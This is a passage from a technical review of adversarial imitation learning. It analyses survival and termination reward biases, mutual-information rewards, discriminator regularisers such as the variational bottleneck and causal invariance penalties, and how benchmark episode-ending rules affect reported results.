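With three quarters of the actions missing, AGAIL matched or came close to GAIL on every task, but it did badly with complete recordings, at least on CartPole and Hopper. The CartPole score is the number of steps the pole stays up, and a score of 18 is roughly what random pushes would achieve.

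Sun and Ma suspect that the demonstrations are at fault, because they came from a single snapshot of an agent whose training fluctuated. If its actions were poor, a method that follows them more closely would do worse. But GAIL also trained on the complete actions, and it scored 189 on CartPole and 2,500 on Hopper. The problem therefore seems to be the guide or its weight. The experiment can't separate the two, because β rises with the share of actions available. Training with every action and a β of 0.25 would show whether the extra actions or the extra weight caused the failure.

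### An agent that always does the opposite

High mutual information does not imply that two actions are the same. Suppose the expert goes left or right equally often, and the agent agrees with it to varying degrees:

| Agreement with the expert | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit |

Mutual information measures how well one action predicts the other, so an agent that always chooses the opposite of the expert's action earns the full bit, while one that copies the expert 90 per cent of the time earns about half as much. A guide trained on the first agent would learn that "left" means the expert went right, and would then reward the agent for continuing to do the opposite.

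InfoGAIL can tolerate this symmetry because swapping its codes has no important effect. But left and right are not interchangeable for an agent balancing a pole, so something other than mutual information has to distinguish copying the expert's actions from reversing them.

### Two independent choices

AGAIL has a more basic difficulty. The agent chooses its action without seeing what the expert did, so once the state is known, the two choices are independent:

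P(a_E, a | s) = π_E(a_E|s) · π(a|s), and therefore I(a_E; a | s) = 0

This holds for every policy, including a perfect copy of the expert's. If both go left half the time in some state, they agree half the time by chance, and neither action helps predict the other. InfoGAIL avoids this because its policy receives the code before acting, so the action can depend on the code within a single state.

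The two actions can still share information across states. Suppose the expert always goes left in one state and right in another, and the two states are equally common. The expert's and agent's actions, pooled over both states, share one bit whether the agent copies the expert or does the opposite in each state.

But the guide's input includes the state as well as the agent's action, and here the state alone identifies what the expert did. A fully trained guide gives the expert's action a probability of 1 whatever the agent does, so both of the agent's actions earn the same reward. L bounds the information that the agent's action and the state provide together, so it can reach its maximum even when the agent's action contributes nothing.

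The preference for the expert's action then has to come from elsewhere, and in AGAIL the discriminator can supply it indirectly. For example, pushing the cart the wrong way tips the pole into positions the expert never visits, where D(s) is low. This works only if the wrong action leads to different states, since the discriminator can't otherwise distinguish it from the expert's action.

The expert's actions, where available, provide more direct signals. An ordinary GAIL discriminator takes the state and action together as input, so it gives a low D to a reversed action that the expert never takes in that state. A behavioural cloning loss, −ln π(a_E|s_E), also distinguishes the two cases. It is 0.105 for a policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 for one that gives it 0.1.

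A partly trained guide may still help. If it relies partly on the agent's action, and the discriminator has already brought the agent close to the expert, the guide will tend to reward agreement between the two. That could explain the small gains on Walker2d and Humanoid, but the same guide would reinforce reversal if the agent started out wrong.

Sun and Ma train the guide on the expert's and the agent's actions in the same demonstrated state. To calculate a reward, however, they combine an action drawn from the demonstrations with a state and action from the agent's own episode. If the draw ignores the state, the agent gains by visiting certain states, whichever action it takes there. Suppose 80 per cent of the recorded actions are "left". The average reward is then 0.8 in a state where the guide assigns a probability of 1 to the expert going left, and 0.2 in a state where it assigns a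 probability of 1 to the expert going right.

### Information paid at every step

*Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (2019) trains agents to imitate their own better episodes and uses the log-odds reward to avoid a fixed bonus or penalty per step. A mutual information term can bring that bonus or penalty back, whichever formula converts the discriminator's output D into a reward.

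The size and sign of the effect depend on how the term is written. InfoGAIL's bound includes the constant H(c), which is ln 2 for two equally likely codes. An implementation can leave this constant out of the reward, as GAIL's positive reward leaves out a constant of the same size. The table gives discounted returns at γ = 0.99 for three versions of the term, each with weight 1. Q is 0.5 when the guess is no better than chance and 0.9 when it is usually right.

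| Q at every step | Steps | ln Q | ln Q + ln 2 | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | −6.6 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | −69.3 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −1.0 | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | −10.5 | 58.8 | 90.0 |

With ln Q, each extra step adds a penalty, so the term has a termination bias that is strongest early in training, before the styles separate. Adding ln 2 removes the bias then but creates a survival bias once Q becomes accurate. The constant reward that Li and colleagues added to keep the car on the road would also offset the penalty from ln Q, though they don't give its size.

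The absorbing state of Kostrikov and colleagues makes the first two versions equivalent, because a constant then adds the same total to every policy's return. It doesn't make them neutral, because it replaces the termination bias with a survival bias. All codes lead to the same absorbing state, so Q can do no better than 0.5 there. With ln Q, ten readable steps followed by the absorbing state return −63.7, while 1,000 readable steps return −10.5.

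The underlying problem is that the agent collects the same information repeatedly. A two-way code contains one bit, however long the episode lasts. Once a car has overtaken on the left, later frames add nothing new about the code, but the per-step reward continues as long as they reveal it. A better-behaved version would pay only for the improvement in the guess:

ln Q(c | first t steps) − ln Q(c | first t−1 steps)

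Without discounting, these rewards add up to ln Q(c|τ) + ln 2, which is at most 0.693 per episode. This version needs a network that can process a growing trajectory. Li and colleagues avoided that extra computation and did not test this version.

AGAIL uses the guide's output, Q, directly as a reward. Q and AGAIL's other reward, D, are never negative, so both favour longer episodes. With continuous actions, Q can become very large because it is then usually a probability density. For a robot with three joints, a Gaussian prediction with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each joint has a peak density of about 63, while D can't exceed 1.

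Survival bias could also explain some of the benchmark results. On Hopper, the score fell to about 1,000 as β rose, which is the score of a robot standing still. An oversized survival bonus, like that of eᴰ, could have that effect. On Humanoid, a fall ends the episode, and all the scores are so far below the 10,000 or so of a competent walker that every agent probably fell early. A larger bonus for staying up could raise such scores without any closer imitation, which may be why the agent with all the actions beat the one trained on the true reward by 12 per cent. Survival bias can't explain the failure on CartPole, where longer episodes are better. None of the four tasks would penalise an agent for delaying a successful ending.

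### The 2023 proposal for unbiased rewards

Judging by its title, *Learning Unbiased Rewards with Mutual Information in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Liu, Huang and Wu, 2023) addresses reward bias more directly. It is a paper for ICASSP, a signal-processing conference. A data page from July 2023 (Zhang, 2023) has code for a method called MI-GAIL. Its contributor, Lihua Zhang, is probably the paper's first author, but the page is titled *Addressing Implicit Bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning* and doesn't mention the conference paper.

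The title and the data page do not specify the two variables, how the method estimates their mutual information, or whether it uses the estimate as a reward or a loss. Those details would have to come from the paper's text or the code. The title and the data page also contain no results, so they provide no evidence that the method removes reward bias.

The data page lists demonstrations for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, but high scores on these tasks would not rule out a survival bias.

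## Extra losses on the discriminator

SAIL's closeness weight corrects the reward after the discriminator has produced it. Other methods add a loss to the discriminator's training to change what it learns. Most of them try to keep the discriminator from relying on features unrelated to the task.

### A gripper of the wrong colour

Suppose people record demonstrations of a robot arm lifting a block, then paint its light gripper dark before the agent starts training. Every expert image shows a light gripper and every agent image shows a dark one, so the colour identifies the source perfectly even though it is irrelevant to lifting.

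Suppose the discriminator's log-odds are the sum of two terms. The first is 2 when the block is in the air and −2 when it is on the table. The second is 6 when the gripper is light and −6 when it is dark. The agent can change only the first term.

| Agent's behaviour | D from block alone | Positive reward | D from block and gripper | Positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block in the air | 0.881 | 2.127 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
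| Block on the table | 0.119 | 0.127 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The colour reduces the benefit of lifting from 2.0 per step to less than 0.02. With the log-odds reward, lifting earns −4 and not lifting earns −8. Lifting is still better by 4, but both rewards are negative, which creates the same termination bias as the lamp in the camera images.

The problem gets worse as the agent improves. Once the agent lifts the block as often as the expert does, the discriminator can tell the two apart only by the colour, so the reward no longer depends on what the agent does.

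Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested this on simulated robot arms with 100 human demonstrations per task. Changing the gripper's colour made an adversarial agent worse at lifting, even though they had randomly varied the brightness and contrast of the training images. When they put two extra blocks on the table, the discriminator used a less obvious feature. It reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks started in the 100 demonstrations, and then classified 25 new demonstrations as the agent's. The agent did much better when its training episodes started from the recorded block positions, because the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the agent's episodes from the demonstrations.

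General limits on the discriminator's complexity don't reliably help. It has to see where blocks are in order to recognise lifting, and an irrelevant feature is often the easier one to learn, so a strong limit may leave that feature and remove the useful one. Żołna and colleagues instead collected images that could differ only in irrelevant ways, namely the first ten frames of each episode, before the arm had done anything useful. Their discriminator maximises

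G(expert, agent) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(early expert, early agent)

where G is the usual objective. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, the second term trains it to do worse on them. With the two extra blocks on the table, this raised the best score in the first 12 hours of training from about 30 to about 180, out of a possible 200. The result also depended on the random image changes, without which the score was about 10.

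The early frames reveal only differences present at the start. They would show a repainted gripper but not a person's hesitation halfway through a task.

Both agents in that comparison also stopped an episode once the discriminator's score had stayed above the episode's median for ten steps. This kept successful behaviour rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator could still associate it with the expert. But Żołna and colleagues used the positive reward, so if a critic treated this early stop as a real ending, the agent would lose future reward by succeeding.

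### The variational discriminator bottleneck

An earlier and more general approach limits how much information of any kind the discriminator can use about its input. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) puts an encoder in front of the discriminator. The encoder turns a state s into a random code z, drawn from a bell curve p(z|s) whose centre and width depend on s. The discriminator receives only z. The more the curves for different states overlap, the less information z carries about s.

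The mutual information between state and code is hard to compute, but it has an upper bound:

I(s;z) ≤ E[KL(p(z|s)‖r(z))]

Here r(z) is a standard normal distribution. Peng and colleagues hold this bound at a chosen limit I_c by training on

min over D and p, max over β ≥ 0: E_expert[−ln D(z)] + E_agent[−ln(1−D(z))] + β(E[KL(p(z|s)‖r(z))] − I_c)

The KL term averages over equal numbers of expert and agent states. After each update of the discriminator, the weight β changes as well:

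β ← max(0, β + step size × (average KL − I_c))

β rises when the code carries more information than the limit allows, which increases the penalty on information, and falls towards zero when the code carries less.

Peng and colleagues set I_c to 0.5 for imitation. If the code is a single number and every curve has a standard deviation of 1, a curve centred on μ has a KL of μ²/2, so this limit lets the encoder put the expert's states at +1 and the agent's at −1. The best possible discriminator would then be right 84 per cent of the time. Narrower curves could raise this to about 90 per cent. When the agent was learning a dance, their discriminator's accuracy settled at about 80 per cent, while an ordinary GAIL discriminator soon told the expert from the agent almost perfectly.

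The agent receives the positive reward, with D calculated at the centre of the curve. In the example, a state at −1 has a D of 0.119 and gives a reward of 0.127. An unrestricted discriminator could push both numbers close to zero, leaving the agent with little to learn from.

The main test used a simulated humanoid that learned each skill from one motion-capture clip. The table shows the average error in its joint angles, in radians, over three training runs.

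| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck with gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck more than halved GAIL's error on every skill except running, where there was little room to improve. Adding noise to the discriminator's input without limiting the information helped much less on everything but the backflip. Adapting the weight β during training also helped. With a small fixed β the agent did no better than with GAIL, and with a large one it learned quickly at first but ended up worse.

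These errors partly measure how long the humanoid stayed up. A fall ended the episode, and every remaining step counted as an error of π radians. An agent that copied the clip perfectly for 90 per cent of the time and then fell would have an average error of 0.31 radians. The bottleneck may help here by strengthening the survival bias of the positive reward, since even easily recognised behaviour now earns some reward at every step. This bias would not hurt an agent on any of the five skills.

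The bottleneck limits how much information the discriminator can use but doesn't select which information it keeps. In the gripper example, the colour identifies the source better than the block does, so a discriminator with a small code is most accurate when it stores the colour. The agent would then earn about 0.127 per step whether or not it lifted anything. Peng and colleagues have some evidence that the limit can steer a discriminator towards relevant features. When a character learned to run from video, the restricted discriminator responded mainly to the image area around the character, while the response of GAIL's discriminator showed less structure. But they had rendered the demonstration video from a reference motion, so it probably contained no irrelevant mark as reliable as a repainted gripper.

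The same paper also added the bottleneck to AIRL and reused the learned rewards in mirror-image mazes. In the harder maze, plain AIRL scored −0.2, the bottleneck 74.0, and the bottleneck with a gradient penalty 156.5, about the same as an agent trained on the true reward. Every episode lasted 100 steps, so episode length can't explain these differences. The information limit itself may have contributed little, because the random code without the limit scored 62.3, and scores varied between runs by more than 30 points.

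### Causal invariance

If several experts supplied the demonstrations, their differences can help identify irrelevant features. A feature that matters to the task should distinguish expert from agent equally well in every group of data, while an accidental one may work in some groups and fail in others. In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) call these groups training settings and turn the idea into a penalty on the discriminator.

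The penalty multiplies the discriminator's output by a number ω and measures how much the loss in each setting would change if ω moved away from 1. For setting e, the discriminator minimises

L(e) + λ · (dL(e)/dω at ω = 1)²

where L is its ordinary classification loss. A zero slope means that the discriminator has the right degree of confidence for that setting. The paper's algorithm box has the discriminator maximise this sum, which would reward the differences that the penalty is meant to remove.

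Suppose there are two settings, each with equal numbers of expert and agent images. The table gives the share of expert images and of agent images that have each feature.

| Feature | Setting 1, expert / agent | Setting 2, expert / agent | Log-odds from pooled data | Slope in settings 1 and 2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light gripper | 90% / 10% | 60% / 40% | ±1.10 | −0.165, +0.165 | 0.054 |
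| Block in the air | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | ±1.39 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A discriminator trained on the pooled data gives the gripper too little weight in setting 1 and too much in setting 2. Using the gripper lowers the classification loss by 0.26 over the two settings, but at λ = 50 it adds a penalty of 2.7. The total loss is therefore lowest when the discriminator gives the gripper almost no weight. The discriminator can still use the block without any penalty.

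The example also shows two limits of the penalty. First, the settings have to stay separate. If they are pooled, the two slopes cancel and the penalty on the gripper disappears, although Ovinnikov and Buhmann argue that the formulation doesn't need the settings to be specified explicitly. Second, the penalty can't remove a feature that marks all the expert data. If the gripper is light in every expert image and dark in every agent image, the relation is the same in both settings, and the discriminator can use it without penalty.

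Ovinnikov and Buhmann also count a replay buffer as a source of settings, because it holds data from many past versions of the agent. The relevant features change most in this data. An early policy might have the block in the air in 5 per cent of its images and a later one in 60 per cent, so the relation between the block's position and the image's source differs between them. A penalty that treated the two policies as separate settings would discourage the discriminator from using the block.

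### Two-dimensional navigation and walking robots

In the first experiment, an agent moved across a plane to a target. Each of ten expert trajectories passed through an intermediate goal, which varied between experts and did not affect the true score. Ovinnikov and Buhmann tried four penalty weights with GAIL and with AIRL, and four numbers of discriminator updates per round.

The paper describes the penalty's effect as consistently positive, but its table doesn't support that. Only 16 of the 32 results with the penalty beat the corresponding result without it, as one would expect if the penalty did nothing. The best of the four penalty weights beat no penalty in seven of the eight comparisons, but the best of four attempts would beat a single attempt four times out of five by luck alone. GAIL's best score overall came without the penalty.

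The results on walking robots look much better. The experiments used ten demonstrations, a penalty weight of 50, and either PPO or SAC (an off-policy algorithm with a replay buffer).

| Task | GAIL, SAC | With penalty | AIRL, SAC | With penalty | AIRL, PPO | With penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,163 | 4,291 | 361 | 2,010 | 49 | 73 | 4,304 |
| HalfCheetah | 942 | 2,353 | 2,667 | 3,450 | 572 | 976 | 9,018 |
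| Hopper | 3,080 | 3,316 | 3,581 | 3,771 | 171 | 1,422 | 1,710 |
| Walker2d | 3,129 | 3,705 | 2,356 | 4,213 | 25 | 1,362 | 3,985 |

The penalty raised every score in the table and all four scores for GAIL with PPO. It did better than a gradient penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons.

It is less clear that removing irrelevant features caused the improvement. PPO keeps no replay buffer, so with PPO the settings could come only from differences between the demonstrations, yet the penalty still helped. It may have helped by weakening the termination bias. Without the penalty, AIRL with PPO scored 171 on Hopper and 25 on Walker2d, which is what a robot would get by falling almost at once, as Wang and Li's robots apparently did with the log-odds reward. A penalty that makes the discriminator less confident also makes this reward less negative early in training, so the robot has less reason to end the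 episode. With the penalty, the standard deviations on these two tasks are larger than the averages, so some runs probably learned to walk while others still fell.

Hopper is also a poor measure of imitation here, because GAIL without any penalty already scored 80 per cent more than the expert.

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, defines the settings by the preferences of different experts and applies the penalty to learned rewards that have to work in a changed environment. An appendix reports that the penalty had no significant effect during adversarial training itself. It improved scores when the researchers changed the robot's body mass and then trained a new agent on the finished reward. With AIRL, the average score rose from −3 to 4,163 on Walker2d and from 581 to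 1,880 on Ant.

A simpler penalty on how steeply the discriminator's output changes accounts for much of that improvement. It reached 3,388 on Walker2d and did slightly better than the invariance penalty on Hopper. But on the humanoid, it lowered the score from 4,452 to 1,789, while the invariance penalty raised it to 5,108. Ovinnikov and colleagues tuned the penalty weights separately for each task and say the need for this tuning is the method's main limitation. They also varied the robot demonstrations by adding random noise to a trained policy's actions, which is a weak substitute for using experts with different preferences.

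### Ranking noisy behaviour below clean behaviour

Demonstrations can also mislead a discriminator by being mediocre. *Aux-AIRL*, a 2021 workshop paper by Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), adds a loss to AIRL's discriminator so that the agent can do better than its demonstrator. The algorithm replaces a share η of the agent's actions with random ones and compares the values that the learned reward gives to the results:

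L_aux = E[value when η ≥ η₀] − E[value when η < η₀]

Minimising this loss pushes the reward for noisier behaviour below the reward for cleaner behaviour. The assumption is that random actions make any reasonable policy worse, so moving away from noisy behaviour also improves the policy.

On HalfCheetah, where the demonstrations scored 1,085, AIRL reached 1,873 and Aux-AIRL 2,192. On Hopper, where the demonstrations scored 1,130, AIRL reached 1,189 and Aux-AIRL 1,454. Each is an average of three runs. Cui and colleagues point out that both tasks reward running faster, which makes it easy to guess what better behaviour looks like. They add that the new loss conflicts with the aim of copying the expert.

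The loss can also introduce a reward bias. Random actions make a Hopper fall sooner, so a constant positive reward is enough to rank clean behaviour above noisy behaviour. In a task where noise delays success, a constant negative reward would produce the same ranking. The bias would usually suit the task, but it would raise the score without making the agent better at recognising good movements.

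### A faster learning rate from a squared penalty

Regularising the learned reward is common in practice, but until recently theory had little to say about how much data it saves. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, prove a bound for a method that regularises both the reward and the policy. The agent has N expert trajectories and runs K episodes of its own. Every episode has exactly H steps, and the reward r lies between −1 and 1. The objective is

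max over r, min over π: J(π_E) − J(π) − (α/2) Σ [ω E_expert(r²) + (1−ω) E_agent(r²)]

The sum runs over the H steps. J is the expected total reward, minus τ times the policy's KL divergence from a fixed reference policy. α sets the strength of the squared penalty, and ω divides the penalty between the expert's behaviour and the agent's.

The penalty changes the agent's own task because part of it depends on where the agent goes. It is a cost to the side that chooses the reward, so the opposing side, the agent, gains by increasing it. For a fixed r, the agent's best response is therefore to maximise

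u = r + ½α(1−ω)r²

When α = 2 and ω = ½, the ideal reward is (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π), by a formula that Al-Hafez and colleagues derived for LS-IQ, which uses the same penalty. This equals 2D − 1, which is twice the D − 0.5 reward that Agrawal tried in the gridworlds.

| D | r = 2D − 1 | u = r + r²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.12 |

The squared term preserves the order of the rewards but makes every reward other than zero a little higher.

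Zhou and colleagues show that the gap between the two sides of this game shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors. To reach an error of ε, the agent needs on the order of 1/ε demonstrations and 1/ε episodes. Two earlier methods for similarly general problems, OPT-AIL and MB-AIL, need on the order of 1/ε² of each in the worst case. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about ten times as much data, rather than a hundred times as much. The result also holds when the expert acts partly at random.

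The gain comes from the curvature that the squared penalty adds to the objective. Without the penalty, the objective is linear in the reward, so small sampling errors can greatly change which reward is best. The penalty gives the objective a definite peak, and the proof uses part of that curvature to cancel the sampling error from the demonstrations and the agent's episodes. The KL term plays a similar role for the policy.

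The two rates apply to different errors, however. The new bound concerns the regularised game, while the older ones concern the plain difference in performance between expert and agent. Zhou and colleagues say that their result doesn't carry over to the plain difference. The bound also contains 1/α and 1/τ, so it grows as the regularisation weakens. If a designer had to shrink α and τ in proportion to ε to keep the regularisation from distorting the result, the requirement would return to about 1/ε².

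The theorem doesn't address survival or termination bias, because every episode lasts H steps. If episodes could end early, the squared term would add a small survival bonus, since it is never negative. It wouldn't remove termination bias, because at D = 0.1 the agent would still lose 0.48 per step and could gain by stopping. A task with early endings fits the theorem only if every episode continues in an absorbing state until step H, and the analysis then assumes the correction that Kostrikov and colleagues proposed.

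Experiments by Al-Hafez and colleagues indicate that the squared penalty isn't enough where episodes can end. In a simple task, an agent had to reach a target area without entering a zone that ended the episode. The expert never entered that zone. IQ-Learn, an earlier method with the same kind of penalty, assigns zero value to everything after an episode ends, and its agent did not reach the target consistently. The agent succeeded when they gave the absorbing state a proper value. In their tests on simulated robots, including the squared term in the agent's objective made little difference.

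## A study of half a million agents and what a fair test requires

Most experiments on reward bias compare a few methods on a few tasks, each with a single choice of settings. A new term can then look good because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the baseline, or because the tasks suit it. To address the tuning problem, Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents with randomly drawn settings. Their study provides the best evidence on how much the absorbing state matters, but it includes no task in which survival bias does harm.

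### Ten tasks and random settings

Orsini and colleagues wrote a single adversarial imitation program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including the reward formula, the absorbing state, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the regulariser on the discriminator. For each agent, the program drew these choices randomly and independently. In a first experiment, the researchers trained 12,083 agents on each of ten tasks. They then dropped the options that had clearly done badly and trained another 25,334 agents per task. Most of their conclusions come from this second experiment.

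Five of the tasks use simulated robots that run or walk: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The other five come from Adroit, where a simulated five-fingered hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Trained programs supplied the demonstrations for eight tasks. The other two are the door and hammer tasks again, with demonstrations recorded from people. Every task had 11 demonstrations, and the agents saw only every twentieth step of each.

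The researchers tested each agent ten times during training, over 50 episodes each time, and averaged the results, so an agent that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same level later. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

To compare two reward formulas, the researchers reported the 95th percentile of scores among all the agents trained with each one, which is the score that one agent in 20 exceeds. A researcher who tries 13 random settings has about a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹³) of beating that score at least once, so the measure approximates the best result of a modest search.

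The 95th percentile is a poor measure of reliability. Suppose one formula scores 0.9 with 6 per cent of settings and 0 with the rest, while another scores 0.8 with every setting. The first has the higher 95th percentile, but a researcher with time for only one attempt should choose the second. Picking the best of 13 settings also requires the true score, which someone who needs imitation learning usually doesn't have.

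Drawing the settings at random makes the comparisons unusually trustworthy, because agents with an absorbing state are no more likely than those without one to have a good learning rate or a large network. The settings greatly affect performance. In the first experiment, nine out of ten Ant agents finished training at or below 0.18, while the best reached 1.10. A comparison that tried only one configuration per method could therefore produce almost any ranking.

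### The absorbing state removes the positive reward's lead

Episodes vary in length on five of the ten tasks: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and the pen task. In the versions Orsini and colleagues used, these episodes ended early only when the robot fell or the hand dropped the pen, so longer episodes were associated with better behaviour.

Without an absorbing state, the positive reward did much better on these tasks than the other formulas, but its lead disappeared when an absorbing state was added. Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the learning came from reward bias, and they call the absorbing state crucial wherever episode length varies.

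Once the absorbing state was in place, the log-odds reward did best on every task with machine-made demonstrations, and the negative reward was only slightly worse. The positive reward fell behind on the Humanoid and pen tasks. A fourth formula, −x·eˣ, where x is the log-odds, did so badly in the first experiment that the researchers dropped it.

A small calculation suggests why the log-odds reward gains so much. Take a beginner with a D of 0.1 at every step, which can either fall at step 10 or walk badly for 1,000 steps. The expert never falls, so suppose the discriminator has learned to output 0.01 in the absorbing state. At γ = 0.99, the returns are:

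| Reward | Falls at step 10 | Walks badly for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, no absorbing state | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| Positive, absorbing state | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| Log-odds, no absorbing state | −21.0 | −219.7 |
| Log-odds, absorbing state | −436.6 | −219.7 |

The positive reward favours walking with or without the absorbing state, so adding the state changes little. The log-odds reward favours falling without the state and walking with it. This may also explain why the results differ from those of Wang and Li, whose log-odds agents scored about zero on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Their agents had no absorbing state, and most learned with PPO, whereas the second experiment here used only off-policy algorithms.

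None of the study's ten tasks penalises an agent for staying in the episode too long. The study therefore shows that survival bias can inflate the positive reward's scores, but it can't measure how much the bias hurts performance on tasks the agent has to finish.

### Why human demonstrations change the ranking

With human demonstrations, the positive reward did best. Survival bias can't explain this, because the agent's episodes on the door and hammer tasks always last 200 steps.

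Orsini and colleagues suspect that the cause is the divergence each formula corresponds to. Because people could stop early and the agent can't, the agent may be unable to match their occupancy measure exactly. Such a mismatch can make the log-odds reward's reverse KL divergence infinite, while the positive reward's Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite.

Suppose one agent has a D of 0.5 at each step until it opens the door at step 120, then spends the remaining 80 steps in a position that appears in none of the human demonstrations, where D is 0.01. Another hesitates for all 200 steps with a D of 0.3 and never opens the door. Without discounting, the first agent totals 84 under the positive reward and the second totals 71. Under the log-odds reward, they total −368 and −169, so the agent that never opens the door scores higher.

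Another result from the study counts slightly against this explanation. Clipping large rewards would also make the penalty for an unfamiliar state finite, yet it did not help agents trained with the log-odds reward. But that comparison seems to pool all ten tasks, so it could hide a benefit on the two tasks with human data.

The true score is also a doubtful measure of imitation on these two tasks. The door score is highest when the door is fully open, but people sometimes stopped shortly before that point, and some of the hammer recordings look like failures. The best agents finished at 3.73 on the door task and 5.55 on the hammer task, where 1 is the human level. Agents can score this high only by departing from what the people did. The positive reward may therefore be better at producing high scores from human data without being better at copying people.

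### Choices that can matter more than the reward

Before an agent trains, a designer may rescale its observations so that each one has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Orsini and colleagues found that this routine rescaling often affected performance much more than the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm did. It helped greatly on some tasks and hurt on others. The task also determined whether it was better to calculate the scale from the demonstrations or from the agent's own experience.

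The study doesn't explain the harm, but inputs that barely vary may be one cause. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.002 in the demonstrations, an agent that is off by 0.1 is 50 standard deviations from the expert. The discriminator can then recognise the agent from that joint alone, whether or not the joint matters to the task.

The study also compared seven regularisers. Spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change, did best overall. A gradient penalty did nearly as well, as did weight decay and dropout, two techniques from ordinary machine learning. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. For human demonstrations, the best choice was a loss that treats the agent's data as a mixture of expert-like and other behaviour, so that the discriminator doesn't have to reject all of it.

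Well-tuned agents performed excellently on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant without a regulariser, but the discriminator then needed a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. This casts doubt on some of the gains reported for extra discriminator losses. In Ovinnikov and Buhmann's experiments, for instance, GAIL with SAC reached only about a tenth of the expert's score on HalfCheetah before they added their invariance penalty. Lowering the discriminator's learning rate might have produced much of the same improvement.

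Regularisers also interacted with the learning rate and, on Ant, with observation rescaling. Varying one choice while keeping the others fixed can therefore produce a ranking that holds only for those fixed values.

The shaping term in AIRL's discriminator made little difference to imitation in this study, and subtracting ln π from the log-odds made imitation worse, mainly with SAC. Fu and colleagues had designed both for transfer to a changed environment, which the study did not test.

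### Which benchmark tasks end early

A task's rules for ending an episode determine which reward bias helps the agent, and they are easy to overlook because they are part of the simulator. The table covers the most common tasks in this literature.

| Task | What ends an episode early | Is longer better? |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Torso too low, or leaning more than 0.2 radians | Yes |
| Walker2d | Torso too low or too high, or leaning more than 1 radian | Yes |
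| Ant | Torso too low or too high | Yes |
| Humanoid | Torso too low or too high | Yes |
| HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Reacher | Nothing | Length is fixed |
| Adroit door, hammer, relocate | Nothing | Length is fixed |
| Adroit pen, 2021 study | Dropping the pen | Yes |
| Adroit pen, current documentation | Aligning the pen with its target | No |
| CartPole | Pole falling | Yes |
| MountainCar | Reaching the hilltop | No |
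| Lunar Lander, BipedalWalker | Success or failure | Depends on the ending |

The limits for the walking robots come from the Gymnasium documentation and can be strict. A Hopper's episode ends when it leans by about 11 degrees, while a Walker2d can lean by 57. The Adroit rules are in the Farama Foundation's *Adroit Door*, *Adroit Hammer* and *Adroit Relocate*, the last of which covers carrying a ball to a target.

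Walking robots dominate the literature, and survival bias helps on all four that can fall. Staying upright can also account for a large part of the score. According to the Farama Foundation, a humanoid earns five points for every step it stays up, or 5,000 over a full episode. The expert in Orsini and colleagues' study scored 9,115, so a humanoid that stood still for a full episode would get more than half of the expert's score.

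The pen task's rule for ending an episode appears to have been reversed. Orsini and colleagues describe episodes that end when the hand drops the pen, but according to the Farama Foundation's *Adroit Pen*, an episode now ends when the pen matches its target. The two versions have the same name, but a reward with a survival bias would help on the old one and hurt on the new one.

The new rule may even give the true score a survival bias. An agent earns 10 points per step for holding the pen close to the right orientation. If it gets closer, it earns a bonus of 50, but the episode ends. An agent that holds the pen just short of success for 100 steps earns 1,000 points, far more than one that succeeds immediately.

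Software versions cause smaller discrepancies. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* reports that earlier versions gave the bonus for staying upright on every step, whether or not the robot was upright, whereas version 5 gives it only when the robot is. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains that Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, used one signal for both real endings and time-outs before version 0.26. Code from that period may therefore have sent an agent to the absorbing state when its time ran out, the error Wang and colleagues warned about.

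### Fixing the episode length

The simplest way to guard against these problems is to make every episode the same length. In *imitation*, Gleave and colleagues did this by turning off early endings in Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. HalfCheetah and Swimmer needed no change. The table gives average scores over five training runs.

| Policy | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
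| Random | −356 | −272 | −60 | 1 | −22 |
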